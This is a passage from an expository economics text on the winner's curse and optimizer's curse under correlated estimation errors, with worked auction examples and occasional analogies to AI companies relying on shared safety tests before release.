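Shared error reduces the excess by the same percentage however many companies there are, so each additional company adds less to the excess than it would if errors were independent. The next table gives the average excess in units of σ.

| Number of companies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
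| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |

Going from five companies to twenty adds 0.70σ to the excess when errors are independent, but only 0.32σ when four-fifths of the error variance is shared (ρ = 0.8). At that correlation, the excess is smaller with five companies than with two independent ones, and smaller with a hundred than with five independent ones.

The winner's error also stays uncertain however many companies take part, because adding companies makes the highest of their own errors more predictable but not the error they share. At ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the winner's error is 0.85σ with five companies and 0.77σ with a hundred, and it cannot fall below 0.71σ.

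Shared error makes it much more likely that every company is too optimistic. With twenty companies whose errors are independent, the chance is about one in a million. At ρ = 0.5 it is 1 in 21, by the same argument as before but with the lowest of 21 draws instead of six. At ρ = 0.8 it is 18% with twenty companies and still 12% with eighty.

*Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) proves that when ρ is above one half, the chance that n equally correlated normal variables are all positive shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − 1/ρ), apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. At ρ = 0.8, that power is −1/4, a much slower decline than with independent errors, where each extra company halves the chance. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) derives the same leading power for a model of correlated events, whatever the probability of each event,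 so that power also applies to the chance that every company's estimate is too high by more than some fixed amount. Additional opinions that share most of the first one's error therefore provide little protection.

### A shared bias

So far, C has averaged zero. If it averages b instead, the average excess becomes

b + σ√(1−ρ) × μ(n)

and the bias appears in full, whatever the number of companies or the value of ρ. Suppose an industry's standard method of reading surveys overvalues tracts by $10 million on average. With σ at $20 million and five companies, the average excess is then $33.3 million at ρ = 0, $26.4 million at ρ = 0.5, $20.4 million at ρ = 0.8 and $10 million at ρ = 1. As the excess due to selection disappears, the bias makes up more and more of what is left. At ρ = 0.5, the chance that all five estimates are too high roughly doubles, from 17% to 35%.

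Strictly speaking, the bias is not part of the winner's curse, because the losers' estimates contain it too, but the winner still pays for it. If a company subtracted exactly the right amount for selection, its estimate would still be $10 million too high on average.

A shared error can act as a bias even if its average is zero in principle. The calculations above assume that each sale brings a new value of C, so that overestimates on some tracts offset underestimates on others. But if companies keep using the same faulty method, C stays nearly constant for as long as they use it, and averaging over many sales does not cancel it. If AI companies adopted a standard safety test that overlooked one kind of harm, their estimates could be too favourable at every release until somebody found the omission.

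### Choosing among options instead of bidders

A closely related problem arises when one decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who takes the estimates at face value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. The paper also considers dependence between estimates, which Winkler had studied with Brooks in their 1980 paper.

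If every option has the same true value, the calculation is the same as for an auction. Smith and Winkler, in passages reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), give an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations for three options. They expect estimates to be positively correlated in practice because the estimates often share elements. For example, several plans for developing one oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there.

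Their illustration has two options with equal true values. The decision-maker is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a fixed amount, and chooses the option with the higher estimate. If the estimates are independent, the chosen one is too high 75% of the time. If they are perfectly correlated, it is too high only 50% of the time and is correct on average. Smith and Winkler conclude that positive correlation reduces the expected disappointment and that negative correlation should increase it. In the formula for auctions, correlation changes the winner's curse in the same direction.

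Options usually differ in true value, however, and these differences reduce the expected disappointment, though by much less than Smith and Winkler (2006) first reported. They considered three options with evenly spaced true values. For a gap between neighbouring options of one standard deviation of the estimation error, they reported an expected disappointment of 0.22, and for a gap of two standard deviations, 0.05. These figures came from a faulty simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them to 0.54 and 0.21.

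Correlation between the true values has the opposite effect to correlation between the errors. *The Optimizer’s Curse* finds that it increases the disappointment. The working model explains why if we let each option have its own true value, with variance τ² and a correlation of r between any two options. Selection then works on real differences as well as on own errors, and the average excess is

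(1−ρ)σ² μ(n) / √((1−r)τ² + (1−ρ)σ²)

A common-value auction is the case r = 1, in which the options' true values do not differ and the expression reduces to σ√(1−ρ) × μ(n). With five options and τ = σ = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the excess from 1.16 to 0.82 when r = 1. When r = 0, the excess falls from 0.82 to 0.47, which is a larger proportional fall. The √(1−ρ) rule therefore holds only if the prize is worth the same to everyone. If one AI company had better safeguards than the others, its more favourable estimate might be partly correct, and the average excess would be smaller.

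Smith and Winkler recommend combining the estimates with prior knowledge of the options' values before choosing. When the options are unrelated and the errors independent, this means moving each estimate towards its prior average according to its own reliability, which removes the expected disappointment completely. The same adjustment left half of the excess in the auction example because a rival's estimate of a tract is also evidence about that tract, whereas an estimate of one unrelated option contains no information about another. Ben-Haim's practical objection is that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. This is a serious difficulty when errors are shared, because the estimates alone do not reveal the size of the shared error.

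### Other forms of dependence

The exact √(1−ρ) result depends on errors being normal and splitting into a shared part and an individual part. Smith and Winkler's two-option illustration departs from this result at intermediate correlations. If each estimate is too high or too low by an amount d, and the errors have correlation ρ, both are too low with probability (1+ρ)/4. The average excess is then d(1−ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.5, this is 50% lower than with uncorrelated errors, whereas the √(1−ρ) formula gives a 29% reduction.

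A similar pattern appears if the companies share an error only some of the time. Suppose five companies all rely on the same source for half of their decisions, and so have identical estimates, but work independently for the other half. Their errors have an overall correlation of 0.5. The average excess is 0.58σ, compared with 0.82σ in the table, because it is zero when they use the same source. All five are too high 27% of the time, compared with 17%. The correlation is the same in both situations, so correlation alone does not determine either figure.

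The average excess still has an upper limit when errors are not normal. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them, and the average gap cannot exceed the gap's root mean square. For two unbiased, equally accurate estimates, the average excess is therefore at most σ√((1−ρ)/2), a special case of a bound in *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (2014). For two companies with normal errors, the excess is about 80% of this limit. The limit falls to zero as ρ approaches 1, so selecting the higher of two nearly identical estimates cannot produce a large excess.

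The correlation can differ between pairs of companies. If the errors are normal and have the same variance, raising the correlation between any two companies never raises the average of the highest estimate. In an extreme case, three of five companies copy one evaluator and the other two copy another. That leaves only two distinct estimates, and if they are independent, the higher one exceeds the true value by 0.56σ on average.

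Negative correlation increases the excess, as Smith and Winkler expected. Owen and Steck's result covers common correlations down to −1/(n−1), which is −0.25 for five companies. At that limit the five errors always add up to zero, so the average of the five estimates is exactly right on every tract. But the highest estimate is on average 1.30σ too high, which is more than when the errors are independent. Companies that examine different parts of the evidence can therefore know a lot collectively even though the most optimistic of them overestimates by more.

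## How much a rational bidder should shade when errors are correlated

When bidders share part of their error, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by less on average. Bidders who know almost nothing about the prize beyond their own estimates should therefore shade their bids less. Bidders with useful prior knowledge also have to allow for the shared error, and whether their bids then rise or fall depends on the auction format and the number of bidders.

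The calculations below assume that bidders care only about their average profit and that they know n, ρ and the variances.

### What a tie would imply about the value

Milgrom and Weber build their equilibrium bids from a function v(x,y), the expected value of the prize to a bidder whose own estimate is x and whose highest rival has an estimate of y. Suppose two companies with independent errors bid for tracts that are worth $100 million on average. The true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of $20 million. The prior average and the two estimates are therefore equally reliable, so v(x,y) is their mean, (100 + x + y)/3.

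In a second-price auction, the equilibrium bid is v(x,x), the expected value if the highest rival estimate equaled the bidder's own. A company with an estimate of $120 million bids $113.3 million. To see why, suppose its rival follows the same rule. If the rival's estimate is $105 million, the rival bids $103.3 million. The first company wins at that price, and the tract's expected value given both estimates is $108.3 million, so the company expects to gain $5 million. If the rival's estimate is $135 million, the rival bids $123.3 million, but the tract's expected value is only $118.3 million. Outbidding the rival would cost the first company $5 million on average.

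Milgrom and Weber's proof generalises this comparison. If every rival bids by the rule, the price is v(y,y), where y is the highest rival estimate. A winner whose own estimate is x expects a profit of

v(x,y) − v(y,y)

Affiliation, with a mild technical condition, ensures that v increases with a bidder's own estimate, so the profit is positive when y is below x and negative when y is above x. A bidder therefore wants to win exactly when y is below x. A bid of v(x,x) does this, because it beats v(y,y) when x exceeds y and loses when y exceeds x. No other bid can do better, so the rule is an equilibrium.

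The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, but it does require rivals to follow the same rule. The argument for bidding one's true value in a private-value auction, by contrast, holds whatever the others do. If a rival bids too aggressively, a bid that ties one's own no longer implies that the rival's signal is also x, as v(x,x) assumes.

With more than two bidders, a tie for the highest estimate also implies that all the other estimates are lower. In the working model, let z be a company's own error in standard deviations, (x − W)/(σ√(1−ρ)), where W is the pooled estimate. The likelihood of a tie at x is then proportional to φ(z)²Φ(z)ⁿ⁻². The company and the rival that ties with it each contribute a factor of φ, and each of the remaining n − 2 companies contributes a factor of Φ.

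Suppose five companies have independent errors and almost no prior knowledge of the tract's value (τ is very large). The average of z is then 0.69, so a company with an estimate of $130 million bids $116.2 million in a second-price auction. Knowing only its estimate and that it had won, the company would value the tract at $106.7 million. It can safely bid more than this because the winner pays the second-highest bid, which equals its own only in a tie.

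### The first-price bid

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so a company that bid v(x,x) would lose money on average. Let F(y|x) be the probability that the highest rival estimate is at most y, given one's own estimate x, and let f(y|x) be the corresponding density. Milgrom and Weber find that the equilibrium bid b(x) must satisfy

b′(x) = (v(x,x) − b(x)) × f(x|x)/F(x|x)

The equation balances the two effects of a slightly higher bid. The company wins some cases it would have narrowly lost, gaining v(x,x) − b(x) in each, but it also pays more in all the cases it would have won anyway. A bidder with the lowest possible estimate bids the full v(x,x). If it bid more, it would lose money whenever it won, and if it bid less, it could gain by raising its bid slightly.

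The solution is

b(x) = v(x,x) − ∫ L(α|x) dv(α,α)

where α runs from the lowest possible estimate up to x, and

L(α|x) = exp(−∫ f(s|s)/F(s|s) ds), with s running from α to x.

The integral in the first formula is the margin. It adds up the increases in v(α,α) over all estimates α below x, each weighted by L. L equals 1 at α = x and falls towards zero as α moves further below x. When rivals' estimates are likely to be close to one's own, f/F is large, so L falls quickly and the margin is small.

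For the company with an estimate of $130 million, the margin is $17.2 million and the bid is $99.0 million, which has a 20% chance of winning. Raising the bid by $1 million would increase this chance by about 1.16 percentage points, and each extra win would be worth $17.2 million, for an expected gain of $0.2 million. The company would also pay $1 million more in the 20% of cases where it would have won anyway, for an expected cost of $0.2 million.

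Only part of the margin is profit, because a first-price winner has usually outbid its closest rival by some amount, and the tract is then worth less on average than it would be in a tie. Of the total shading of $31.0 million, $23.3 million corrects for the winner's curse and the remaining $7.7 million is the winner's average profit.

In *Equilibrium Bidding Strategies in Common-Value Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Thompson and Wright explain the equilibrium using ten bidders whose errors have a standard deviation of 15 and who each subtract a fixed amount from their estimates. The highest estimate is 23.1 too high on average, so if everyone subtracted only that amount, winners would break even, and one bidder could do better by subtracting about 30.6. If everyone subtracted 31.1, one bidder could do better by subtracting only 23.6 and winning more often. In equilibrium, everyone subtracts 26.44,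 no bidder can do better by changing that amount, and the winner makes an average profit of 3.36.

The number of bidders changes the purpose of the shading more than its size. If the five-company example had two companies instead, the total shading would be $35.4 million, and with ten it would be $35.3 million. With two, v(x,x) equals x because two equal and independent estimates are right on average, so all of the shading is margin. With ten, v(x,x) is $22.3 million below x, and the remaining $13.0 million of shading is margin.

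Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Supplement to “Level-k Auctions”*, work through a case in which the two changes cancel exactly. Each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within a/2 of the true value. v(x,x) is x − a/2 + a/n, and the first-price bid is x − a/2, apart from a term that matters only near the bottom of the range of values. The margin between them is a/n, which shrinks as rivals are added, while total shading stays at a/2. No estimate can be more than a/2 too high, so a bidder who follows this rule never overpays.

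### Bidding with almost no prior knowledge

When companies have almost no prior knowledge to weigh against their estimates, their best estimate of V is the same as their best estimate of W. They therefore behave as if they were bidding for W, and their errors in estimating W are independent, with a standard deviation of σ√(1−ρ). Thompson and Wright's shading is proportional to the standard deviation of independent errors, so replacing σ with σ√(1−ρ) gives the shading at any ρ. The table shows the results for five companies with a σ of $20 million. The last two columns are for the first-price auction.

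| Fraction of error variance shared (ρ) | Second-price shading ($ million) | First-price shading ($ million) | Winner's average profit ($ million) | Chance that the winner loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.8 | 31.0 | 7.7 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 9.7 | 21.9 | 5.4 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 6.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

As ρ approaches 1, bids approach the companies' raw estimates. Each company's estimate is equally accurate in every row, so profit falls only because rivals know the same things. Milgrom and Weber remark that in such auctions, expected profit seems to depend more on how private a bidder's information is than on how accurate it is.

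If a shared survey overstates a tract's value by $15 million, all five bids and the price are $15 million higher. No company can avoid this by shading, because it cannot tell a rich tract from an error that everyone has made. At ρ = 0.8, the shared error has a standard deviation of $17.9 million, about five times the winner's average profit.

As with the average excess, only the companies' own errors affect shading here. If an uncertain oil-price forecast added a shared error to the companies' own errors of $20 million, a first-price bidder would still shade by $31.0 million.

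The seller benefits from correlation in this example, because the average price rises to the tract's true value as the winner's profit disappears. In private-value auctions, correlation can reduce the seller's revenue. In simulations by Adadurov and colleagues with many traders, revenue eventually fell as the traders' valuations became more correlated. Those valuations were what the item was actually worth to each trader, so the seller lost revenue when the highest ones moved closer to the rest. In a common-value auction with no prior knowledge, estimates differ only because of error.

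### Bidding with an informative prior

Companies usually know something about a tract before they survey it. Suppose again that tracts are worth $100 million on average and that τ and σ are both $20 million. The table gives the second-price bid, v(x,x), of a company with an estimate of $120 million.

| Number of companies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $113.3m | $111.4m | $110.5m | $110.0m |
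| 3 | $109.7m | $109.1m | $109.1m | $110.0m |
| 5 | $104.9m | $106.3m | $107.4m | $110.0m |
| 10 | $98.3m | $102.7m | $105.5m | $110.0m |

With two companies, correlation lowers the bid from 0.67 standard deviations above the average tract when errors are independent to 0.50 when all error is shared (ρ = 1). With five companies, correlation raises the bid from 0.25 when errors are independent to 0.31 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.50 at ρ = 1.

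The $110 million in the last column helps explain both movements. It is what the company would think the tract was worth based on its own estimate alone, and it does not depend on ρ. Assuming a tie adds information about the rivals. One rival has the same estimate, which is good news because a second estimate also puts the tract above average, but any other rivals have lower estimates, which is bad news.

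If errors are independent and only two companies bid, the other company's estimate confirms the bidder's own and there are no lower estimates, so the bid is above $110 million. With five companies, the three lower estimates outweigh the confirmation. With ten, the eight lower estimates outweigh it by so much that the company bids less than the average tract is worth, even though its own survey was favourable.

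Correlation makes a rival's estimate less informative, whether it agrees with the company's or is lower. If the rival shares most of the company's error, its agreement is weak confirmation. If its estimate is lower, the gap is probably small and is weak evidence about V. At ρ = 1, the rivals' estimates add no information, and the company bids $110 million however many rivals there are. With three companies, the two effects nearly cancel. As ρ rises, the bid dips slightly before it recovers, because the loss of confirmation matters more at first.

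Whether correlation raises or lowers a company's bid can also depend on the company's own estimate. If two companies bid and one has an estimate of $80 million, a matching estimate from its rival would lower its valuation. Correlation weakens this effect, so the company's bid rises from $86.7 million at ρ = 0 to $90 million at ρ = 1.

The effect of correlation also depends on the auction format. In a first-price auction with two companies, a company with an estimate of $120 million bids more as correlation rises, from $94.1 million at ρ = 0 to $98.1 million at 0.5, $102.1 million at 0.8 and $110 million at 1. The value in a tie falls as in the second-price auction, but the margin falls faster, from $19.2 million to zero, because a company whose rival has nearly the same estimate is unlikely to win with a low bid.

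### Separate corrections for own and shared error

A company's own error and the error it shares with its rivals need different corrections. The company can correct for its own error by asking what winning, or tying for the highest estimate, would imply about its rivals' estimates. This doesn't correct for the shared error, because the rivals' estimates contain it too. To correct for the shared error, the company has to move its estimate towards what it believed before anyone made an estimate.

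In the working model these corrections are two steps of one calculation:

v(x,x) = m + β(E[W | tie] − m)

The company first calculates the expected value of the pooled estimate W, assuming a tie. It then moves from the prior average m toward that value by a fraction β of the gap, where β = τ²/(τ² + ρσ²), as before. The table shows both steps for five companies and an estimate of $120 million.

| ρ | Expected W, given a tie | β | Expected V, given a tie |
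|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $104.9m | 1 | $104.9m |
| 0.5 | $109.4m | 0.67 | $106.3m |
| 0.8 | $113.4m | 0.56 | $107.4m |
| 1 | $120.0m | 0.50 | $110.0m |

With independent errors, the first step takes $15.1 million off the estimate and the second takes off nothing, because β is 1. The prior still matters in the first step because it affects what the company expects W to be. With fully shared error, the first step changes nothing and the second takes off $10 million.

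An AI company that relies on the same tests as its rivals has less reason to worry about being the most optimistic of them. But it has more reason to worry that the tests are wrong, and it should give more weight to what it would have believed without them. This partly answers whether it should correct its estimate by more or less than an oil company would.

This second correction, like the one in *The Optimizer's Curse*, is only as accurate as the prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) notes that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably especially when selection is involved. Suppose all five companies think the average tract is worth $10 million more than it is. At an estimate of $120 million, this mistake raises a company's bid by about $2.3 million if the companies' errors are independent and by $5 million if all error is shared.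 A company that distrusts a shared test therefore relies more on its prior, which its rivals may also share.

### The cost of misjudging the correlation

Suppose first that companies have almost no prior knowledge. If five companies in a first-price auction have independent errors but think that four-fifths of their error variance is shared, they shade by $13.8 million instead of $31.0 million. On average, the highest estimate is $23.3 million too high, so the winner loses $9.4 million. If only one company makes this mistake and the others bid correctly, it wins 45% of the tracts instead of 20% and loses about $0.7 million on each.

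A company that makes the opposite mistake and shades too much wins fewer tracts rather than losing money. If ρ is 0.8 and one company shades as if errors were independent, it wins fewer than 1% of the tracts. If all five companies do this, each wins as often as before, but the seller receives less money.

With an informative prior, ignoring correlation altogether does less damage, because it produces two mistakes that partly offset each other. At ρ = 0.8, a company with four rivals and an estimate of $120 million should bid $107.4 million in a second-price auction. If it treats all errors as independent, it corrects too much for selection and not at all for shared error, so it bids $104.9 million, $2.5 million too low. With only one rival, the same approach makes its bid $2.8 million too high.

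In this example, a company that accounts for only one effect of correlation does worse than one that ignores correlation altogether. Suppose it correctly recognises that shared error makes the winner's curse milder, and so corrects less for selection, but forgets to move its estimate towards the prior. It then bids $113.4 million against four rivals, which is $6 million too high, and $118.9 million against one rival, which is $8.4 million too high.

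If all five companies forget the second step and always buy, they still don't lose money on average. They overpay when the shared error is positive and underpay when it is negative, and over many sales these mistakes cancel. The mistakes no longer cancel once the companies can decline to buy. If the seller set a reserve price of $110 million, for example, the companies would buy only tracts with high estimates, on which the shared error is positive on average. Deciding whether to release an AI system resembles this case, because a company goes ahead only when its estimate is favourable enough.

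### An unknown number of rivals

All the bids so far depend on n, but bidders often do not know how many rivals they have. With independent private values, this uncertainty makes little difference, because a risk-neutral bidder's equilibrium bid is a weighted average of the bids it would make against each possible number of rivals. Lauermann and Speit (2023) show in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* that with common values, the uncertainty can change the form of the equilibrium in a first-price auction.

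In the model, the prize has either a high or a low value, and the bidders' signals are independent once that value is fixed. The number of bidders follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random arrivals. A bidder who wins therefore learns something about both the number of rivals and their signals.

Suppose for now that higher signals always lead to higher bids. The winner's curse is then worst for bidders with intermediate signals, because winning may mean that several rivals all had lower signals, which is bad news about the prize's value. A bidder with the highest possible signal wins however many rivals it has, so it learns nothing from winning. A bidder with the lowest possible signal wins only if it has no rivals, and it learns nothing about the prize's value from that, because the number of bidders does not depend on the value.

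Lauermann and Speit give a numerical example in which the prize is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. We can use their formula to calculate the prize's expected value given only that a bidder has won, ignoring the bidder's own signal. At either end of the range, the expected value stays at 0.50. In the middle, it falls to 0.35 with an average of five bidders and to 0.25 with an average of nine.

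The example has an equilibrium in which bids rise strictly with signals when the average is five, but not when it is nine. At nine, competition pushes bids close to the expected value of the prize given a win. That value falls as signals rise over the lower part of the range, so bids cannot both stay close to it and keep rising.

Bidders with different signals then make the same bid. If the auctioneer breaks ties at random, a tied bid is more likely to win when few others have made it, so joining a tie offers some protection against the winner's curse. But a bid just below the tied one wins mainly when there are few or no rivals, which is when the prize is worth more on average. Bidders with low signals therefore compete to make the highest bid below the tie. If bids can be any amount, no such highest bid exists, and Lauermann and Speit prove that with enough expected bidders the auction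 has no equilibrium. If bids must be in whole cents, bidders with low signals cluster at two adjacent amounts, while those with high signals still bid more the higher their signals are.

Their model has no shared error. Adding one should make the dip in the middle shallower, because a bidder learns less about V from winning when rivals' estimates are nearly the same as its own. At ρ = 1 there would be no dip. AI companies may not know how many others are considering a similar release, so being the most willing to go ahead could mean that the others were more pessimistic or that there were few others. When bidders with different signals make the same bid, an observer cannot work out their estimates from their bids.

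## What published and copied information does to bidding

In the auctions described so far, each company knew only its own estimate when it bid. In practice, sellers and outside experts publish information about a prize, bidders watch one another, and some rely on a survey that a rival has also seen. Published information usually raises the price, and bidders usually earn nothing from copied information. Whether either kind of information makes anyone's estimate more accurate depends on where the information's errors come from.

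### Why publishing an appraisal raises the price

Milgrom and Weber prove that a seller in a second-price auction raises the expected price by publishing any signal that is affiliated with the prize's value and the bidders' estimates. This is one case of the linkage principle, by which tying the price to more information raises the seller's expected revenue in their symmetric model.

Suppose again that two companies make independent errors. The average tract is worth $100 million, and the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of $20 million. If the companies estimate $130 million and $110 million, the one with the lower estimate sets the price. It bids $106.7 million, the tract's expected value if both companies had estimated $110 million.

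Suppose the seller publishes an appraisal that is as accurate as either company's estimate and has its own independent error. The losing company's bid assumes that its rival's estimate is $110 million. If that were true, the appraisal would average $106.7 million and leave the bid unchanged on average. The rival's estimate is actually $130 million, so the appraisal averages $113.3 million and raises the losing company's bid to $108.3 million on average. The winner pays the extra $1.7 million.

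The proof generalises this. The company that sets the price bids as if it had tied with the winner, but the winner's estimate is always higher than its own, so an appraisal affiliated with the estimates tends to be more favourable than the price-setter assumed. In this example, publishing the appraisal raises the average price across all tracts from $92.5 million to $94.4 million and cuts the winner's average profit from $7.5 million to $5.6 million. On any one tract, the appraisal may be unfavourable and lower the price.

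Milgrom and Weber show that a seller cannot do better by publishing only favourable appraisals than by always publishing, because bidders who know the policy will treat silence as bad news. They conclude that "honesty is the best policy," provided that the seller can commit to it and bidders believe what the seller publishes. If there is a reserve price, a bad appraisal may drive bidders away. The seller then has to adjust the reserve price to the appraisal, so that the same companies take part whether the appraisal is good or bad.

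The same reasoning explains why some auction formats raise more money than others. In a first-price auction, the winner's payment depends only on its own bid. In a second-price auction, it depends on the runner-up's estimate, and in an English auction, on the estimates of all the losers. These estimates are affiliated with the winner's, so a company with a higher estimate can expect to pay more even if it does not change its bid. Expected payments therefore rise more steeply with the winner's estimate than they do in a first-price auction. Since a winner with the lowest possible estimate expects to pay the same in every format, the formats with the steeper rise raise more money.

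### Learning from rivals who drop out

With only two bidders, an English auction is equivalent to a second-price auction, because it ends as soon as one of them quits. With three or more, the remaining bidders can learn from seeing others quit.

Suppose three companies have estimates of $130 million, $115 million and $85 million, with the same variances as before and independent errors. Each initially plans to bid up to what the tract would be worth if the other two had the same estimate as its own. The company with the lowest estimate therefore quits at $88.8 million. The other two can work out from this that its estimate was $85 million, so the company with the highest estimate lowers its limit from $122.5 million to $111.3 million, and the middle company lowers its limit from $111.3 million to $103.8 million. The middle company quits at its new limit, and the winner pays $103.8 million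 for a tract with an expected value of $107.5 million.

In a second-price auction, the middle company would not have known the lowest estimate, so it would have bid $106.2 million whatever that estimate was. In the English auction, its limit depends on what it has seen. If the lowest estimate had been $105 million instead of $85 million, it would have stayed in until $108.8 million. Averaged over all tracts, the price is $95.8 million in the English auction and $95.3 million in the second-price auction. According to Milgrom and Weber, the extra information weakens the winner's curse, so companies bid more aggressively on average, even though a pessimistic rival makes them more cautious on a particular tract.

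When a company drops out, its rivals learn only about the pooled estimate, W. If the shared error is positive, every company stays in longer than it should, and its rivals take this as evidence that the tract is worth more.

### When publication lowers the price

The linkage principle depends on all its assumptions, and plausible changes to them can reverse it. *Information in Auctions* (Jewitt, 2004), a draft marked preliminary and incomplete, describes several cases in which publishing information costs the seller money. In one, a vineyard owner is selling the vineyard to bidders who have each tested the sugar in this year's grapes. The sugar depends on the vineyard's quality and this year's weather, and the owner has weather records. Publishing them would help every bidder judge the vineyard but lower the expected price.

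The records are not affiliated with the other variables as the theorem requires. Given the sugar readings, better weather means a worse vineyard. More importantly, the records make each bidder's private reading more informative about the vineyard, and bidders profit from private information. Jewitt notes that the example works equally well if the bidders all borrowed the same biased instrument and the seller must decide whether to have it publicly recalibrated. The instrument's bias is then the shared error, C, in the working model.

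Jewitt has a more extreme example in which university departments compete to hire a student. Each department privately knows something about how much the student's adviser exaggerates. Without a letter from the adviser, that knowledge is useless, so the departments bid up to the value of an average student. With a letter, each department can interpret it slightly differently, so the winning department can expect a profit at the student's expense.

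Publication can also lower the price if bidders value the same feature differently. Suppose a tract holds either heavy or light oil, with equal probability. One company can refine only heavy oil and the other only light, and the tract is worth $100 million to the company that can use it and nothing to the other. If neither knows the type, both bid $50 million in a second-price auction, and the seller receives $50 million. If the seller publishes the type, the company that can use the oil bids $100 million and wins, but the price falls to zero because the other company bids nothing.

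*The Winner’s Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (Chen, Nguyen and Shum, 2026) finds that, in a related model, revenue falls as the seller discloses more. It also gives a two-bidder case in which winning is good news about the prize's value, the reverse of the winner's curse.

Another difficulty is that the linkage principle can fail when more than one item is sold. Perry and Reny (1999), in *On The Failure of the Linkage Principle in Multi-Unit Auctions*, give a counterexample with two bidders and two units. In the single-unit proof, equal bids imply equal estimates, and publication does not change who wins. If each bidder wants both units but values the second less, its bid for a first unit competes with its rival's bid for a second. Equal bids then come from unequal estimates, and publication can change how the bidders divide the units. This matters in practice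 because the US Federal Communications Commission relied partly on the linkage principle when it chose open auctions to sell many spectrum licences.

Open bidding can also help bidders collude against the seller. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* shows that the information an ascending auction discloses can affect how easily bidders can collude. Milgrom and Weber's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that bidders compete.

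### Copied information earns nothing

Suppose a third company joins the auction for the tract that the first two estimated at $130 million and $110 million. It has done no survey but has copies of both estimates. In a second-price auction, the company with the higher estimate bids $120 million, so the newcomer has to pay that much to win. The two estimates together imply that the tract is worth only $113.3 million, so the newcomer cannot make money even though it knows more than either rival.

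Milgrom and Weber prove a general version of this for a second-price auction with a single common value. They call a newcomer's signal a garbling if it adds no information about the prize beyond the two highest existing estimates. A garbling may be an exact copy, a noisy copy or a partial summary. If the other bidders follow their equilibrium rule, a newcomer with such a signal cannot earn a positive expected profit.

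The highest existing bid assumes that the two highest estimates are tied. The second estimate is actually lower, so the prize is worth at most the amount of that bid. The price is therefore at least as high as any value the newcomer could infer from the same evidence, and its best response is to stay out.

In a first-price auction, a bidder expects zero profit in equilibrium if another bidder has all the same information. Milgrom and Weber give an example with three bidders, two of whom have the same estimate of V, while the third has an independent and less accurate one. The first two compete away any profit from their shared estimate, but the third may still earn something. This illustrates their remark that profit depends more on whether a bidder's information is private than on how accurate it is.

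*Competitive Bidding and Proprietary Information* studies an auction in which one bidder is better informed than the rest, and finds that the others expect to earn nothing. The third bidder in Milgrom and Weber's example can do better because it knows something the others do not. Xu and Cavallo study second-price auctions where bidders hold different information about a public component of the value, and find that a bidder may be better off knowing less about that component.

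### Choosing which information to have

If private information is more profitable, bidders have a reason to seek information their rivals lack, so the error correlation, ρ, depends partly on their choices.

Suppose two companies buy the same survey before a second-price auction, with the usual variances. Their estimates are identical, so they bid the price up to the tract's expected value and neither makes a profit. If one of them secretly commissions a separate survey instead, equally accurate but with independent errors, it earns $3.3 million per sale on average, including the sales it loses, so it would pay up to $3.3 million more for that survey than for the shared one.

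Bobkova (2024), in *Information Choice in Auctions*, studies a related choice, whether bidders learn about the common part of a prize's value, like the amount of oil in a tract, or the private part of the value, like each bidder's cost of extraction. Learning about the common part gives bidders correlated estimates, while learning about their private values gives them independent ones. Private values alone determine who ought to win, so if two bidders learn only about the common part, the one who values the prize less wins half the time.

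In the simplest version, two bidders each choose one part of the value to learn about, and both signals are equally informative about the bidder's total value. In a second-price auction, they learn only about their private parts. Bobkova's 2021 working paper explains why by supposing that both learn about the common part instead. If one bidder switched to its private part and kept the same pattern of bids, it would still win half the time, and the prize would be worth as much to it on average when it won. But it would pay less on average, because the losing bid sets the price, and that bid would be lower on average since two unrelated bids tend to be further apart than two related ones.

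The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so it benefits from knowing how little it needs to bid. Bobkova (2018) points out in *Knowing What Matters to Others*, an earlier version of the paper, that correlation helps the winner avoid outbidding its rival by more than necessary.

Bobkova's online appendix has an example in which the common part of the prize's value and each bidder's private part are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both bidders learn their own private parts and bid accordingly in a first-price auction, each expects a profit of 1/6. One bidder could instead learn its rival's private part, work out the rival's bid and barely outbid it. It would always win, paying 3/4 on average for a prize worth 1 on average, so its expected profit would be 1/4. So it is not an equilibrium for both bidders to learn only their own private parts, though it is in the corresponding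 second-price auction.

In the final version of the paper, Bobkova also lets bidders divide their effort between the two parts, and finds that they learn more about the private part and less about the common part in a second-price auction than in a first-price one. Bobkova predicts that when a second-price auction has only two bidders, they learn nothing about the common part. With more bidders, learning only about the private part is still an equilibrium, but Bobkova rules out other equilibria only under extra assumptions.

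In other models, bidders have reasons to learn about one another. Buyers in *How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions* (Pernoud and Gleyze, 2024) can pay to learn about their competitors before deciding whether to investigate their own valuations. A buyer that learns it has little chance of winning can save the cost of investigating further. Losing buyers then often know their own valuations poorly and compete less aggressively, which lowers revenue. Bobkova attributes the difference between the two results to this saving.

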